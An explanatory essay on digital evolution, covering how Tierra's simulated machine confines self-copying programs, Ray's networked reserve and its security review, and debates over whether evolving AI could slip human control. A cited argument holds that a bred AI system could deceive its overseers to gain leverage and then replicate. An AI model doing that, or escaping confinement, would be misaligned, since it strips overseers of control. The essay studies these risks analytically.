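# Confining digital evolution to sandboxes, and whether it could be released

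## How digital evolution works and how a sandbox confines it

Digital evolution is evolution by natural or artificial selection among computer programs or other digital entities. The programs multiply with slight variations, which later copies inherit, and some variants leave more copies than others. Engineers mostly use the process as a search tool. They write a test, score every program on it and breed from the best scorers. This is imposed selection, because people set the goal. In a smaller line of research, people set no goal. The programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time and memory, and those that copy themselves well among their competitors become common. Such programs are digital organisms, and their selection is unimposed because it results from the competition itself.

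The idea of digital evolution is about as old as the computer. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) cites a count of as many as ten independent inventions in the 1940s and 1950s. The mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, self-reproducing machines that could survive some mutations and pass them on. Nils Aall Barricelli, working in von Neumann's group at Princeton between 1953 and 1956, ran the first substantial experiments and saw patterns in a row of cells reproduce, exchange material and live off one another. For the next thirty years most people in the area worked on optimisation, until a 1987 workshop revived the older ambition under the name "artificial life".

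Almost all of this work has taken place in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or reach outside. Some researchers want a bigger sandbox, some want a tighter one, and others want none. Tierra, which the tropical ecologist Thomas Ray wrote at the end of 1989, is the system to start from because selection is not imposed on its programs and its sandbox is unusually complete.

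### The conditions for evolution, and how Tierra meets them

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, whose offspring inherit the variations, and in which some variants reproduce more than others. None of these conditions requires chemistry. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, restates them for a computer as self-replication, with heritable variation, in a finite environment. The environment's finiteness matters because a slow copier in unlimited memory would fall behind a fast one but never disappear, whereas once memory is full, each new program must replace an existing one.

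Copying comes first. Tierra sets aside a block of the computer's memory, which Ray named the soup, with room in most of the early runs for 60,000 instructions. A run begins when the experimenter puts one hand-written program into it. This "ancestor" is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes how:

- It searches memory for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
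- It requests a free block of that length and copies itself there, one instruction at a time.
- It executes a "divide" instruction. The daughter gets a simulated processor of its own, and the mother loses the right to write in the daughter's block.
- It goes back and requests another block.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to replicate the first time and 813 each later time, because it measures itself only once. On Ray's 20-megahertz laptop, which ran about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, the descendants of a single ancestor filled the soup in roughly two minutes.

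Each program has exclusive permission to write in its own block, a protection Ray compares to a cell membrane. But any program may read and even execute its neighbours' code, which is how parasites arose in Tierra.

Differences in reproduction come from two queues. In one, a routine called the slicer gives each program a short turn, because a real processor does one thing at a time. The number of instructions in a turn is proportional to *L*^*p*, where *L* is the program's length and *p* is a number the experimenter picks. Copying takes a number of instructions roughly proportional to *L* (the ancestor uses about ten for each one it copies), so the number of turns a program needs to produce one daughter is roughly proportional to *L*^(1−*p*). At *p* = 1, length makes no difference. At *p* = 0, all programs get equal turns, so a program half as long breeds about twice as fast, and the population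 evolves toward shorter code. Ray did not choose the survivors in Tierra, but by choosing *p* he influenced which programs survived more than the phrase "natural selection" might suggest.

The reaper uses the other queue to remove programs, starting once the soup is about 80% full. New programs join at the bottom, and the reaper removes the one at the top. A program moves up one place when an instruction it executes fails, and it can move down one place when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. As a result, sound programs mostly die of old age, but badly broken ones die sooner. A dead program loses its memory block and its turns, but its code stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

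Real computers copy too accurately to supply the variation evolution needs, so Ray added errors deliberately. During copying, Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of an 80-instruction program's daughters have a copying error. It also flips bits anywhere in the soup at a slower rate, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, which ensures that no program lasts forever. The simulated processors are slightly unreliable too, so an instruction that should add one to a number occasionally adds two, or nothing. These mistakes don't change any genome directly, but they can spoil a replication and so produce an odd daughter.

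Tierran programs need no extra mechanism for inheritance. A program's body and its genome are the same string of bits, so a mutant that can still copy itself also copies its mutation.

### How the enclosure came about

Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, reports that Ray originally planned to let self-copying programs made of real machine instructions compete in the memory of a real personal computer, not a simulated one. Ray would keep the machine off any network, label it "containment facility" and fix metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. The worry that the programs might escape was reasonable for the time. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Internet Worm, had spread across the computer networks, although it could not evolve. Levy argues that Ray's programs would evolve, and that selection would favour whichever were hardest to eradicate, much as DDT favoured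 resistant insects. The bars would not stop a careless or malicious person who had a copy of the programs from releasing them.

In October 1989 Ray took the plan to artificial life researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. According to Levy, two of them, Christopher Langton (who had organised the 1987 workshop) and Doyne Farmer, suggested that Ray invent a computer, simulate it inside a real one, and let the organisms evolve in the invented machine's language. This was possible because, as Alan Turing had shown, any digital computer can imitate any other. If somebody copied the organisms out of the simulation, their code would not work anywhere else.

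The group also objected that the proposal would fail. Computer code is "brittle", meaning that a random change to it nearly always produces junk. Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist who was there, later said of the proposal, "I thought it was hopeless" (Grow by Ginkgo, 2021).

Ray's own account, *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), devotes most of the meeting to the objection about brittle code and does not mention the containment suggestion. It presents the simulated computer as ordinary engineering practice, like simulating an aircraft before building it. The story that Langton and Farmer suggested containment therefore depends on Levy's account. It is plausible, though, because Ray's first paper, written much closer to the events, gives safety as the most urgent of three reasons for using a simulated machine. The second reason is that a simulated machine can move to new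 hardware when the old becomes obsolete. The third is brittleness, and Ray adds that it potentially makes the other two moot.

That is a large concession, because an escaped program could evolve only if real machine code were at least somewhat evolvable. If random changes nearly always break real code, Ray's first design would have produced very little evolution, and the metal bars would have held only an ordinary, decaying worm. Researchers have since measured how brittle real code is, but nobody involved had measurements in 1989, and the simulated machine was the right choice whether or not real code could evolve.

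### Why a simulated computer confines

A program in memory is a sequence of numbers. It does something only when a processor reads the numbers as instructions, and the processor determines which operation each number stands for.

Tierra is an ordinary program written in C. On an organism's turn, Tierra fetches the next number from that organism's block, finds which of 32 operations it stands for, and calls a small routine to carry out the operation. The routine might add one to a stored value that acts as a register, or copy a number from one place in the soup to another. Tierra then advances the organism's simulated instruction pointer and repeats. While Tierra runs, the real processor executes only the program's own instructions and never treats an organism's numbers as instructions.

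The organisms are therefore data to the real machine. Ray (1995) writes in *Containment* that a Tierran organism is no more likely to work on a real computer than a Macintosh program is to run on an IBM PC. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), in the University of Delaware's magazine, compared the organisms outside Tierra to a text file.

The interpreter, the C program that fetches instructions and looks them up, doesn't evolve because it is outside the soup, where mutations occur. It doesn't copy itself or vary, and a person has to install it, as Ray's *Network Tierra FAQ* explains. The rules the organisms live under therefore stay as Ray wrote them from one generation to the next.

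And every action passes through that interpreter. This is the part that does the most work, I would argue, if one had to pick: an organism can act only by way of the 32 operations, and no sequence of them, however long evolution has been polishing it, adds up to an operation that isn't on the list. The first instruction set had no input or output whatsoever, according to the manual, Virtual Life's *Tierra.doc* (1998). There was no instruction for opening a file, so no organism could open one. (For a later networked version Ray had the same interpreter handle every request to move between machines.)

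The guarantee depends on the interpreter being correct. If an organism tries to write to an address outside the soup, the interpreter must block the write, and a missing check would let it change the memory of the real program. Ray's manual describes the software as research grade and says it may contain bugs. Ray also defended Tierra by comparing it with electronic mail. People are uncontrollable and sometimes malicious, he argued, but their messages do no harm in transit because they are only data. That defense also depends on the program handling the data having no such flaw. One of the ways the 1988 worm spread was through a flaw in a widely used mail program.

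### Sandboxes that run ordinary code

Most sandboxes in use today work on another principle. A phone's operating system, or a container on a server, lets ordinary machine code run directly on the real processor and restricts what that code may do. The hardware blocks access to other programs' memory. For anything else, such as opening a file or contacting another machine, the code has to make a request to the operating system, which checks the request against a list of permissions. (The "virtual machines" that cloud companies rent out belong here too, despite the name. They imitate real computers, so the code inside them would run perfectly well outside.)

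Tierra also has a gatekeeper of this sort, which the *Network Tierra FAQ* explicitly compares to protected memory. But Tierra has a second barrier, because its genomes are written in a language that the machines outside can't run directly. If a permission is too broad or a check is missing, code can leave an ordinary sandbox as a working program that the machines outside can run. A Tierran genome that escaped through a similar hole would be meaningless bytes to those machines. It could do something there only if it happened to contain a second program, in a language it had never run in.

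A person could translate a program out of Tierran. Ray had done the reverse with the ancestor, which began as a self-copying program for a real computer before Ray rewrote it in Tierran. The language barrier stops accidents and simple theft, but not a determined programmer. Such a programmer would get a self-copying program in brittle code, which was already easy to write.

The second barrier greatly slows programs down. At twelve million instructions an hour on a 20-megahertz processor, each instruction an organism executes takes about 6,000 ticks of the real clock, including record-keeping. Ray chose ease of modification over speed, so a better interpreter could narrow the gap, but the slowdown helps explain why people with useful work to run prefer permissions.

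### What the enclosure gives the experiment

The simulated machine provides safety and also gives the organisms a language they can evolve in, so finding a safer way to run real code would not be enough reason to drop it.

Ray noticed that the machine language of Intel's processors has a much larger vocabulary than the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter words, which stand for 20 amino acids. Real machine instructions are typically 16 to 32 bits long, which allows tens of thousands to billions of patterns, mostly because instructions contain numbers ("jump to address 5,012"). Ray removed the numbers, which let him fit each instruction into five bits. All 32 five-bit patterns are valid, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction.

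Without numbers, a jump needs another way to specify its destination. Ray based his method on the way molecules bind when their shapes fit together. A Tierran jump carries a short pattern, such as 0001, and execution moves to the nearest occurrence in memory of the complementary pattern, 1110. If there is no match within range, the simulated processor sets an error flag, ignores the jump and carries on, whereas a real program might well crash.

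Ray's first instruction set worked on the first night, so he learned nothing about why it worked. As he points out, he had tested only one language and had nothing to compare it with. Three more instruction sets followed in 1992, and evolution went differently in each, but it remained unknown which features made the difference.

The enclosure also makes the experiment repeatable. Successive runs of Tierra differ, and Levy calls it probabilistic, but its randomness comes from a random-number generator whose starting value, or seed, the program records. By reusing the seed and settings, an experimenter can run the same history again and look at whatever they missed, which a field biologist cannot do.

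The records are also better than a field biologist's. Tierra can log every birth and death, and compare each new organism's genome with its parent's and then with a bank of known genomes. A new genotype gets a name made of its length and three letters, such as 0080aaa for the ancestor. By the time Levy wrote, Ray's bank held over 29,000 genotypes in more than 300 sizes, and Ray could put any of them back into a fresh soup, alone or with a chosen rival.

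All of this depends on the sandbox being closed. A seed reproduces a run only if no unrecorded input comes in from outside, and a log of births is complete only if no births happen elsewhere. Opening the sandbox therefore reduces experimental control as well as safety, and the loss of control is certain even if the loss of safety turns out to be small.

Later researchers mostly kept the arrangement. Tierra's best-known successor is Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Ofria, Bryson and Wilke's *Avida* (2009) presents it as a research platform with detailed control over experimental settings and many measuring tools. Pennock's *Avida ED User Manual v1.4* (2006) lists exact repeatability among the classroom edition's settings, alongside the mutation rate. On *Avida*, a software page from CSIC, the Spanish national research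 council, Miguel Fortuna's group describes it as the most widely used artificial-life platform for studying evolution. Unlike Tierra's organisms, Avida's cannot read or execute one another's code by default. They can also earn extra processor speed by performing logical operations that the experimenter has decided to reward, so an Avida run can combine a goal set by the experimenter with competition for space that nobody imposed.

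## What "open" means when humans do not choose the survivors

People who write about Tierra and its successors often call them open, which is an odd word for programs that cannot even open a file. It has at least three meanings in this literature:

- Selection is unimposed. No person sets a test or picks the parents.
- Evolution is open-ended. New kinds of things keep appearing, and the population never settles down for good.
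- The environment is open. The evolving programs exchange resources or information with the world outside the experiment.

Writers easily switch between these meanings. Levy calls Tierra open-ended because it finds its own standard of fitness, which concerns selection and doesn't establish how long the novelty lasts. Ray used the word the same way when he defined a living system as one that copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. If Tierra stops producing novelty, its programs are not alive by his definition.

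*Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) reports that every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral, meaning that their differences had no effect on survival. The programs still had possibilities left to explore, because a soup of 60,000 five-bit instructions holds 300,000 bits and so has 2^300,000 possible contents, of which a run could visit only a tiny fraction. Taylor found much the same pattern in the other artificial worlds of the time, with an early burst of activity followed by very little.

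### Having one kind of openness without the others

Tierra therefore has unimposed selection but neither of the other two properties. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes part of this point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), writing that Tierra and systems like it are "open" only in the sense that humans don't impose selection, and that they stay safely inside their sandboxes.

An open environment can also occur alone. Suppose a shop uses a genetic algorithm to breed layouts for its website, shows them to visitors and keeps the ones that sell the most. Visitors supply information from outside in every generation, but the shop chose sales as the test, and the process ends once it finds a layout that no other outsells. An open environment also falls well short of a release, since the layouts in this example reproduce only when the shop copies them.

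Open-ended evolution is the hardest of the three to show in isolation because it is hard to show at all. The usual example is life on Earth. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* (2026) calls the biosphere "effectively open-ended" because about four billion years have passed without a clear sign of saturation. The word "effectively" is needed, since no finite record can prove that novelty will continue.

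Open-ended evolution does not require selection to be free of human control, though, and some engineers pursue endless novelty while controlling which candidates reproduce. *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution*, which reviews methods for evolving robots, describes one such method, called novelty search. This method drops the task objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, with people deciding how to measure the difference. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, likewise combines open-ended exploration with tests that people chose. Other experimenters hope that an open environment will keep evolution going, and Spore.fun put AI agents on public cryptocurrency networks partly to test this.

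Researchers also disagree about how large the novelties in open-ended evolution have to be. In a "major transition", things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) contrasts two views of these transitions. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry hold that the ones in life's history could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more. The other view is that truly open-ended evolution is bound to produce them. Taylor points out that a Tierran program could never have become a group of processes working in parallel until Ray and a colleague wrote that ability into a later version. The original Tierra was therefore incapable of open-ended evolution if major transitions are required, but it might have been capable if a steady supply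 of new adaptations is enough, even though it didn't produce one.

### Fitness that nobody writes down

In a genetic algorithm, the engineer writes a fitness function that gives each design a score. In the simplest version, a design's expected number of offspring is its score divided by the population's average score, so a design that scores 12 when the average is 6 will have two offspring on average.

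Tierra has no explicit fitness function. A program's fitness is the number of copies it leaves, which can be found only by running the system and counting them. *Creativity in Evolution*, a paper on artificial worlds of this type, explains that selection comes from the scarcity of memory and processor time. Ray calls the result an "implicit" fitness function.

The function is implicit partly because it changes with the other genotypes present. One of the genotypes in Ray's collection, 0045aaa, has 45 instructions and lacks the routine for copying itself, so it leaves no offspring when placed alone in the soup. Among copies of the 80-instruction ancestor, it runs a neighbour's copying routine instead, and because it is short, it reproduces faster than its host wherever the settings favour small programs. It can search only 200 to 400 instructions away, so when hosts become scarce, most of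 the parasites find none and the reaper soon removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall together indefinitely. If 0045aaa is placed next to a certain resistant genotype of 79 instructions, it reproduces a little and soon dies out.

The same 45 instructions therefore have three different fitnesses. A formula that predicted them would need the rest of the population as an input, including which programs are neighbours, and that population is a product of earlier selection. Ray told Levy that selection favours efficiency at first, in line with "the size bias we set up", but that most later evolution comes from programs exploiting one another.

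People can impose selection even when its target keeps moving. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred simulated creatures that fought in pairs for possession of a cube. A creature's success depended on its opponents, which were evolving too, and Taylor counts the resulting arms races among the most impressive results in the field. But Sims had designed the contest himself, whereas nobody had designed parasitism as a contest for the programs in Tierra.

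### What the designer still decides

Nobody scores the programs in Tierra, but before the first one ran, Ray chose the 32 instructions, the mutation rates, the amount of memory, how processor time depends on length, when programs die, how far a program can search, and the ancestor. Several of these choices had large effects.

When Ray set the rule for dividing processor time to favour small programs, small parasites proliferated. When he set it to favour large ones, genomes usually grew to several hundred instructions and stopped, though in one run they passed 23,000. Under a neutral setting, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million executed instructions.

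Mutation could wipe out a whole population. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their typical genome had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, although Ray had not changed the mutation rate. At that rate, a genome that long picks up between 0.3 and 1.4 copying errors in each daughter, and Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted". A third population died abruptly when Ray raised the rate.

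The instruction set has a less visible influence by determining what programs can do to one another. Tierran programs can use a neighbour's code, as parasites do, but they can't take its instructions away to build a daughter. Taylor points out that new code is created from nothing, so programs have nothing to eat and no food chain can form. He suspects that this weakens the pressure to evolve better weapons and defences, and helps explain why novelty stops appearing.

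People can still influence selection in Tierra through the conditions they set. Every evolving population lives under conditions it did not choose, such as the gravity that limits the size of elephants, and these conditions alone do not amount to breeding. But in Tierra, a person chose the conditions and could change them after seeing the results. An experimenter who tries one setting after another until genomes grow long is doing some selecting, although among whole worlds rather than programs.

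Researchers disagree about whether a designer could ever withdraw completely. Some argue that the programmer must always fix part of how organisms reproduce in advance. Taylor replies that how much must be fixed depends on how much of an organism exists in the shared world. In Tierra, a program's code is in the soup, the memory that all programs share, but its registers and stack are not, and the system supplies a new set to each daughter. If those parts were in the soup too, a program would have to build them for its offspring, and the way it built them could evolve. The designer would still have written the rules for the smallest elements of the world.

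A reasonable test is whether the designer could have named the winners in advance. Ray knew which way Tierra's size setting would push selection. But according to Levy, he thought a program needed at least sixty-odd instructions to copy itself, so he did not expect a successful program with 45. By this test, the designer mostly did not impose selection in Tierra. Avida does worse when the experimenter turns on rewards for tasks. In its best-known study of how complex features evolve, the experimenters rewarded nine logical functions of increasing difficulty, so, as Taylor says, they had engineered the drive towards complexity into the environment.

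### Breeders and ecosystems

The current argument about evolving AI uses a different pair of terms, taken from *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the virus-evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry. In a "breeder" scenario, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from open environments and human control erodes. The Living Library, a digest of governance research, reprints the paper's abstract.

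Each definition combines features that can occur separately. Tierra is one of the paper's examples of ecosystem evolution, according to Boudry, and its selection arises without a human judge. But its environment is closed, and nobody has lost any control over it, since Ray could end any run by stopping the program that simulated it. Tierra is therefore good evidence about what selection produces when humans don't impose it, but very little evidence about whether people lose control of it.

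A breeder can also have one of the two powers without the other. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) uses the terms "domesticated" and "feral", which correspond roughly to breeder and ecosystem. It treats control of reproduction as the usual mark of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since the great majority choose their own mates. Darwin described another intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to.

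A population can also move from one scenario to the other. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that an AI system bred by people could deceive them to gain leverage, and through that leverage become able to replicate with heritable variation. This would make the ecosystem scenario possible.

### More and less Darwinian processes

The ancestor and its descendants in Tierra meet the standard conditions for natural selection, formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. These conditions don't specify what causes the differences in reproduction, which could be a kennel club's choices or a famine. Distinguishing a breeder from an ecosystem therefore requires a finer scale.

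In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) proposes asking how Darwinian a process is, on several scales at once, instead of whether it is Darwinian. Reproduction is also a matter of degree. Hundreds of aspen trunks may grow from a single root system, and biologists have long disagreed about whether a new trunk is an offspring or more of the same tree. A lichen, which is a partnership of a fungus and an alga, sometimes reproduces as a unit, but the fungus can also send out spores alone, which have to meet a suitable alga before they form a new lichen.

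Boudry and Friederich list other scales from the same framework: how accurately offspring resemble their parents, whether small changes in the genome mostly have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck and location. Populations that score high on all the scales are "paradigm" cases, and the rest are more or less marginal. Boudry and Friederich add a scale for how far intelligent agents direct the process, which they consider the most important one for AI. People can direct the variation, by designing the changes, or the selection, by deciding what survives. They think directing the selection matters more, because even random changes will add up to whatever the selector is looking for.

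Tierra is not a paradigm case on all of these scales. Its copying is accurate but imperfect, as it should be, and Ray designed its language so that mutations would do less damage than in ordinary code. But a parasite's success depends heavily on whether it is born near a host. A genetic algorithm might rank higher than Tierra on that scale, because a good score counts the same anywhere in the population. So "unimposed" describes only one of the scales, and a process can be free of human selectors without being Darwinian to the highest degree.

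### Who selects, and where does it run?

For questions about confinement, two of the differences matter most: the source of the selection and the location of the programs.

| System | Who selects? | Where does it run? |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | People, through the score they write | Usually inside one program that its owner controls |
| Avida with rewarded tasks | Partly people, through the rewards, and partly competition for space | Inside a simulated computer |
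| Tierra | Competition for memory and processor time, under rules that Ray wrote | Inside a simulated computer |
| Computer virus | No one sets a goal for the copies, though defenders delete those they detect | On other people's real computers |

Down the first three rows, human control of selection weakens while the enclosure stays shut. The computer virus is out in the world, but it hardly evolves. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because their copies differ in success but have no source of mutations, and Ray had said in 1991 that viruses and worms replicate "but fortunately" do not evolve. Better viruses normally appear because people write them. Some viruses do alter their own code to avoid detection, as Boudry notes, but selection can accumulate the alterations only if later copies inherit them and some copies survive better than others.

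None of the four systems combines Tierra's kind of selection with the virus's freedom of movement. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to tell how close an AI system has come to that combination, since a difference of degree is of little use to a regulator who can't measure it. The paper lists five properties to check for: the ability to create new instances of itself, changes that persist from one instance to the next, a mechanism for producing variation, selection pressure, and access to the outside through, for example, web browsers, cloud computers or robots. Tierra has the first four, and a virus typically has the first and the last. But the list doesn't distinguish selection by benchmark score from selection by success at evading deletion, so an assessor who wanted to tell a breeder from an ecosystem would still have to ask who set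 the pressure.

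## The case for giving digital evolution more room

Tierra and most of the artificial worlds like it eventually stopped producing anything new. One explanation is that evolution inside a sandbox runs out of things to respond to. People who accept this have drawn different conclusions. Ray wanted a much larger sandbox that confined the programs in the same way. Others have put reproducing programs on public networks, where strangers can trade with them, talk to them and attack them. Whether the explanation supports removing the sandbox or only enlarging it depends on what the small worlds lacked.

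### What the small worlds lacked

Five years after Tierra's first run, *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) attributed the problem to copying time. A program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly will outbreed a longer, more elaborate one. Any extra ability has to bring enough benefit to make up for the time it takes to copy, and a single uniform block of memory offered little opportunity for that. Copying time can't be the whole explanation, though, because genomes usually stopped growing even when Ray's settings favoured large programs.

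Ray modeled his solution on the Cambrian explosion. By his account, life on Earth was single-celled for almost three billion years, until large animals with nervous systems appeared abruptly about 600 million years ago. He thought such a burst needed a large space of partly isolated habitats whose conditions differ and sometimes change. The habitats could be quite simple. Some tropical rain forests grow on clean white sand, and their many thousands of species are adapted mostly to one another. Ray therefore expected that a varied environment would only have to start the process, and that the organisms would then become one another's environment.

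In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) make a broader argument for opening the environment. They say that Tierra and Avida stalled because their rules were fixed and their surroundings static, so the organisms eventually exhausted what was possible. They argue that a system typically has to keep exchanging energy, matter or information with its surroundings to produce lasting novelty. They appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder increases in an isolated system. The Earth avoids this by taking in concentrated energy from the sun and giving off waste heat.

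This doesn't physically separate Tierra from the Earth, since the computer that runs Tierra also draws power and gives off heat. A closed digital world does lack new information from outside, but the Earth doesn't clearly show that evolution needs it. Sunlight has supplied the biosphere with energy for billions of years, but it carries almost no information about how to build an elephant. Nearly all of that information arose on Earth, as organisms adapted to one another and to a large and changing planet. The history of life is at least as good evidence for the importance of size, variety and time as it is for the importance of contact with anything outside the system.

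Both arguments also assume that digital evolution stalled for lack of room. Ray was less sure in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, a 1998 progress report. He wrote that digital evolution had not yet had enough time and space, but that the digital medium might be a poorer one that would never support rich evolution. In 1995 he had been more inclined to favour the digital medium. He imagined robots discussing whether to build a computer out of methane, ammonia and water, and sided with the robot engineers who asked why anyone would bother when silicon was so much better. If the problem is the medium, or rules like the ones that left Tierra's programs with nothing to eat, a bigger world of the same kind will also stall, though later.

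### Ray's plan for a network-wide reserve

Ray, by then at the ATR research laboratories in Japan, proposed to spread Tierra over thousands of volunteers' computers. Each volunteer would install the program, which would run whenever the machine had spare processor time, much like a screen saver, and the organisms could move between machines. Since spare time depends on when people work, the supply would shift around the world each day, and Ray imagined organisms migrating to stay on the night side of the planet. If they all moved to the best machine, they would leave one another too little processor time, so he also expected selection for some way of spreading out. An organism that could sense these conditions and act on them would at last have a use for a longer genome.

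Ray proposed leaving the organisms in the reserve to evolve without human breeding, then harvesting the useful ones. He argued that breeding only produces variations on species that already exist. People bred wild corn into high-yield corn, but nobody could have bred algae into corn. A person who had seen only algae would never think of corn, and even with a full description of it would not know how to get there. "Digital naturalists" would study the wild organisms and take any that did something useful into a laboratory to domesticate. Ray expected the first products to be software for navigating networks. He ruled out accounting software and anything else that needs exact calculation, and compared the likely products to a guard dog, because an owner can't check a puppy's neural circuitry but can find out whether it barks at strangers.

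The volunteers were a weak point in the plan. Ray asked them for a long commitment because nobody knew how long complex software would take to evolve, and he feared that they would give up within days, weeks or months if they got nothing in return. He offered them a tool for watching the organisms on any participating machine, but admitted that it would not show them much.

### How the larger enclosure stayed closed

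Ray kept the simulated machine, so an organism was still only data to the volunteer's computer. To move, the organism executed an instruction that the local Tierra program interpreted. That program sent the organism's genome to the Tierra program on another machine, through a channel that existed only between Tierra installations. As *Containment* explains, the organisms could not sense the real network.

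According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, Tierra replaced any destination address an organism gave with the closest matching address of a participating machine before the request reached the network. If a mutation scrambled the address, the organism would land in another volunteer's copy of Tierra and not on a bank's server. It also could not read a volunteer's disk.

Traffic was harder to settle in advance because nobody knew how much the organisms would produce. Ray planned a hard limit on how much each organism could send, so that a mutant could not flood the network. If total traffic was still too high, he would charge organisms for access so that they would evolve to use the network less. Unlike a hard limit, which works whatever evolves, a charge depends on selection pushing in the direction the designer wants.

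Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, who had become famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project's security. In 1995, he and ten others, including two of Avida's creators, attended a workshop on Tierra. The public mostly worried that the organisms would escape onto the internet. The participants agreed unanimously that this was not a realistic possibility, because the virtual machines confined the organisms, and spent their time discussing what people might do to the reserve.

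Thousands of linked Tierras would form a general-purpose computer, possibly the largest in the world, and somebody might want to use it. Shimomura suggested that a hacker could design an organism that competed well and also did the hacker's calculations, such as cracking codes. It would multiply in the reserve and might even evolve to do the calculations better. Ray replied that domesticated organisms don't survive in the wild, just as bananas planted in a rain forest die. The calculations would be a burden, so selection would remove either the organisms that performed them or the code for performing them. Some of the others thought a talented programmer might still make it work long enough to get a result. Ray pointed out that it would be easier to set up fake machines on the network and flood the reserve with new copies faster than selection could remove them. Everyone agreed that flooding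 could work, and they wanted tools to detect it.

The other worry was privacy. Organisms could use an instruction called TPing to find out, among other things, how fast Tierra was running on another machine. Tierra used only spare processor time, so its speed could suggest whether the owner was at the keyboard. The participants decided to explain both risks to volunteers in the documentation and leave the decision to them.

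This leak would have been hard to close, because Ray wanted organisms to exploit the differences in speed. Network Tierra was therefore slightly open as well as large. Computer owners' daily habits influenced which organisms survived, and information about those habits could get back out.

The unanimous verdict on escape was reasonable, given how a simulated machine confines its programs, but it rested on what the designers thought the system did. Shimomura had opened the discussion by separating what people want a system to do, what they think it does, and what it really does, which only testing can show. Nobody had attacked a working system. Institutions had offered about 130 machines for a trial network, and according to Ray (1995), in *A network experiment*, the main idea was to give Shimomura something to experiment on, but he did not want to do that during the workshop. Ray drafted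 the workshop's report, and Shimomura is not listed among the eight participants who commented on it.

Manor Askenazi did carry out a small test of the argument about hijacking, by trying to replace the reserve's wild organisms with working code. He chose not to use flooding, which he found inelegant. *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (Ray, 1996) describes how he instead wrote very fast copiers that would wipe out the wild organisms and then kill themselves, leaving empty memory for the organisms that carried the useful code. The attempt failed because mutants that didn't kill themselves left more descendants, so the suicidal behaviour evolved away before the takeover was complete. This supports Ray's claim that selection removes burdens, although one failed strategy can't show that every other strategy would fail. It also suggests that a self-destruct routine is unreliable inside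 a genome that can mutate.

### What evolved on the network

The organism that Ray wrote for the network was more elaborate than Tierra's first ancestor. Its "cells" were threads, meaning that several simulated processors ran parts of one program at the same time. Ray (1998), in *The Network Ancestor*, describes two types of cell. Two reproductive cells shared the work of copying the genome, while eight sensory cells looked for a good place to send the daughter:

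- Each sensory cell collected a TPing report from a different machine.
- The cells compared the reports in pairs. They preferred machines with a high ratio of speed to number of cells already living there, that is, with the most processor time per resident.
- Three rounds of comparison reduced eight reports to four, then two, then one.
- The reproductive cell sent the daughter to the winning machine.

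Copying the genome took 1,030 steps and a round of sensing took about 510, so the sensory cells could complete two rounds for each daughter. They kept the winner of the first round for the second, so they examined fifteen machines in all.

To select against organisms that stayed at home, Ray added an "apocalypse" that killed everything on a machine at random intervals. Choosing destinations carefully could also help. Ray (1998) measured conditions over 48 hours on a network of 148 machines and found Tierra asleep on 37% of them, typically because the owner was using the computer. An organism that arrived at a sleeping machine died. If an organism sent its daughters to machines at random, about 63 of every 100 would survive the journey. An organism that always avoided sleeping machines would save all 100, or about 1.6 times as many, so its sensory cells would be worth having as long as they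 added less than about 60% to the time needed to produce each daughter. Choosing fast machines would add to the benefit.

Selection at first did the opposite of what Ray hoped. In three trials between November 1996 and January 1997, on about 140 machines in Asia, Europe and the United States, the sensory cells degenerated and the organisms ended up with a single type of cell. Ray (1998) describes a run in *Non-functional Sensory System* in which a later descendant grew 256 reproductive cells and no sensory ones. After copying the genome, the cells scattered along it and executed whatever code they landed on. The organism still reproduced, because one cell would happen to execute the instruction that released the daughter. Another would send the mother to a random machine.

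In October 1997 Ray traced this to errors in the C code behind TPing, which had limited the organisms to reports from the same few machines and kept them from sensing about 90% of the network. Their sensory cells had used up time and given them almost no information. Once Ray fixed the errors, the sensory cells persisted indefinitely. He had accidentally run a controlled comparison between two cases with much the same world and organism, only one of which had working senses. It is the best evidence in this line of work that a varied environment can make the benefits of complexity outweigh its disadvantages.

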